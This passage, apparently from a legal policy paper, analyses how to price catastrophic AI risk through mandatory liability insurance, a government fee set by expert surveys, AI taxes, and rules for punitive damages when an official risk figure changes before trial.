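An insurer has its own money at stake and sets its price before anything goes wrong. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would be barred from releasing its system. Weil was still arguing for this in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on insurance requirements, strict liability and punitive damages.

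In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who by then worked for an AI insurance company, proposes a stricter requirement. It would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to named catastrophic risks, with coverage of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use insurers they individually own, because those would do little to restrain them. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail at limits much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to force the insurance industry to pool the risk if they did not.

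Insurers' past performance gives this plan mixed support. Cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks. But insurers were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and for the business losses from Covid-19 lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have already thought of but bad at pricing others, though governments did not foresee these events either. Many insurers are now avoiding AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants new policies to reverse this.

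A court could not use an insurance premium as its catastrophe figure, because an insurer does not price losses above its coverage limit. If a policy covers up to $2 billion, a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe costs the insurer an expected $4 million, while the total expected loss is $2 billion. The premium might still be useful evidence of the probability, if an expert could separate out the parts that cover the insurer's costs, its profit and smaller risks.

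Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government the insurer instead. Anyone training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses from disasters. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, while independent experts and the developers would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly. Developers would pay even if their systems never had a near miss, which avoids a major weakness of punitive damages.

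To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 40 percent of respondents choose 1 in 1,000 when the group expected 20 percent to choose it, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to do the same. A developer would still want to understate its risk, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

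Honest experts can still be wrong, and the survey would not remove the disagreement in the clinical-trial case. If half of them put the risk at 0.2 percent and half at 0.002 percent, the ordinary average would produce a fee of about $1 billion. The geometric average, which is a tenth of the high estimate and ten times the low one, would produce a fee of $200 million. Trout's paper doesn't specify which average to use. Once the developer has paid the fee, a court should award the patients only their $10 million, because punitive damages would charge the developer twice for the same risk.

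Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with more contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer. This would reward developers for sharing the cost of research that helps them all.

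The main precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, criticizes the old government fee, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Trout still sees the nuclear system as a success that AI policy can learn from, but accepts that compulsory insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

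Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a poor model because it protects companies from their largest losses. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make highly capable AI safe. A fee that accurately reflected the risk would answer much of his objection, but setting it would require the same probabilities that Trout doubts courts can estimate.

### A tax

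Trout describes the government fee as a kind of tax, but a more conventional tax would have practical advantages. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and that tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments. They also suggest using the revenue to fund AI oversight, which could include the agency work described above.

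It is hard to decide what a tax on catastrophic AI risk should charge for. A carbon tax can charge for each ton emitted, but Faivre and Cen describe the capability, probability and expected harm behind catastrophic AI risk as "inherently speculative." The government could instead tax something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, but developers could restructure their models to stay below any threshold. Tax breaks for good safety test results could encourage developers to improve their scores without reducing the danger.

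For the risks from large models, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which would fall on the companies that gain most from building them. They acknowledge that it would not price particular harms. If the clinical-trial developer had $2 billion of such profits and paid a 10 percent tax, it would owe $200 million whichever expert was right, and even if it had never run the trial. A dangerous developer with no profits would owe nothing. The tax would go to the government and would not affect what the patients could recover.

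Lobbying could weaken the figure further, since AI companies are rich and well organized while the people who would benefit from it are scattered. Lobbying could weaken a legislature's schedule of damages for the same reason.

None of the recent tax measures that Faivre and Cen describe charges a developer for the catastrophe it might cause. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Virginia lawmakers approved a tax tied to the electricity that data centers use.

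### If the figure changes before judgment

Between 2021 and 2025, the federal carbon figure rose from $51 to $190 and was then withdrawn. A major lawsuit can last that long. Suppose the clinical-trial developer releases its system while the official figure is $200 million, a new administration withdraws the figure, and the jury reaches its verdict a year later. The court would have to decide whether the old figure should still apply. Weil's formula does not settle this because it does not refer to an official figure. Trout's fee avoids the problem because developers would pay at a rate fixed until the next survey.

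For punitive damages, the better rule is to use the figure in force at the time of the conduct. That fits Weil's formula, which judges the risk by what the developer should have known then. The developer could have looked up the $200 million before deciding whether to go ahead, but a later figure could not have influenced that decision. This rule would also give neither side a reason to delay the trial in the hope that a new government would set a more favorable figure.

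American law offers some support for it. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply new federal damages provisions to earlier conduct, but said that new procedural rules can often govern pending cases. Courts would probably treat a change in a floor or a fixed amount like the damages provisions and not apply it to earlier conduct. A presumption is harder to classify because it formally changes only what each side must prove, but in the clinical-trial case it would probably decide the amount.

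The rule needs an exception for mistakes. If the agency discovered that it had misplaced a decimal point, courts should not hold the developer to the wrong number. Withdrawing a figure for political reasons is different because it provides no new evidence about the risk. In that case, a court could stop treating the figure as binding for later conduct but still let the jury consider it as evidence of what the developer should have known.

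Compensatory damages need a different rule because they are meant to measure the actual loss. A court compensating someone for carbon dioxide emitted in 2022 should prefer the best estimate available at trial to the 2022 federal figure.

A legislature can make a figure more durable by writing it into law. Minnesota's statute still requires the use of the EPA's carbon values, even though the agency has withdrawn them. But Congress could override a state's AI figure. The House and Senate drafts would both limit state AI laws, though whether the limits apply to a damages rule would depend on their wording.

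Choosing the date of the conduct could also be hard. A developer might train a system in one year, release it in the next and then update it every few weeks while the official figure rises. One workable rule would be to use the figure in force at the last update before the injury, when the developer could still have withdrawn the system.
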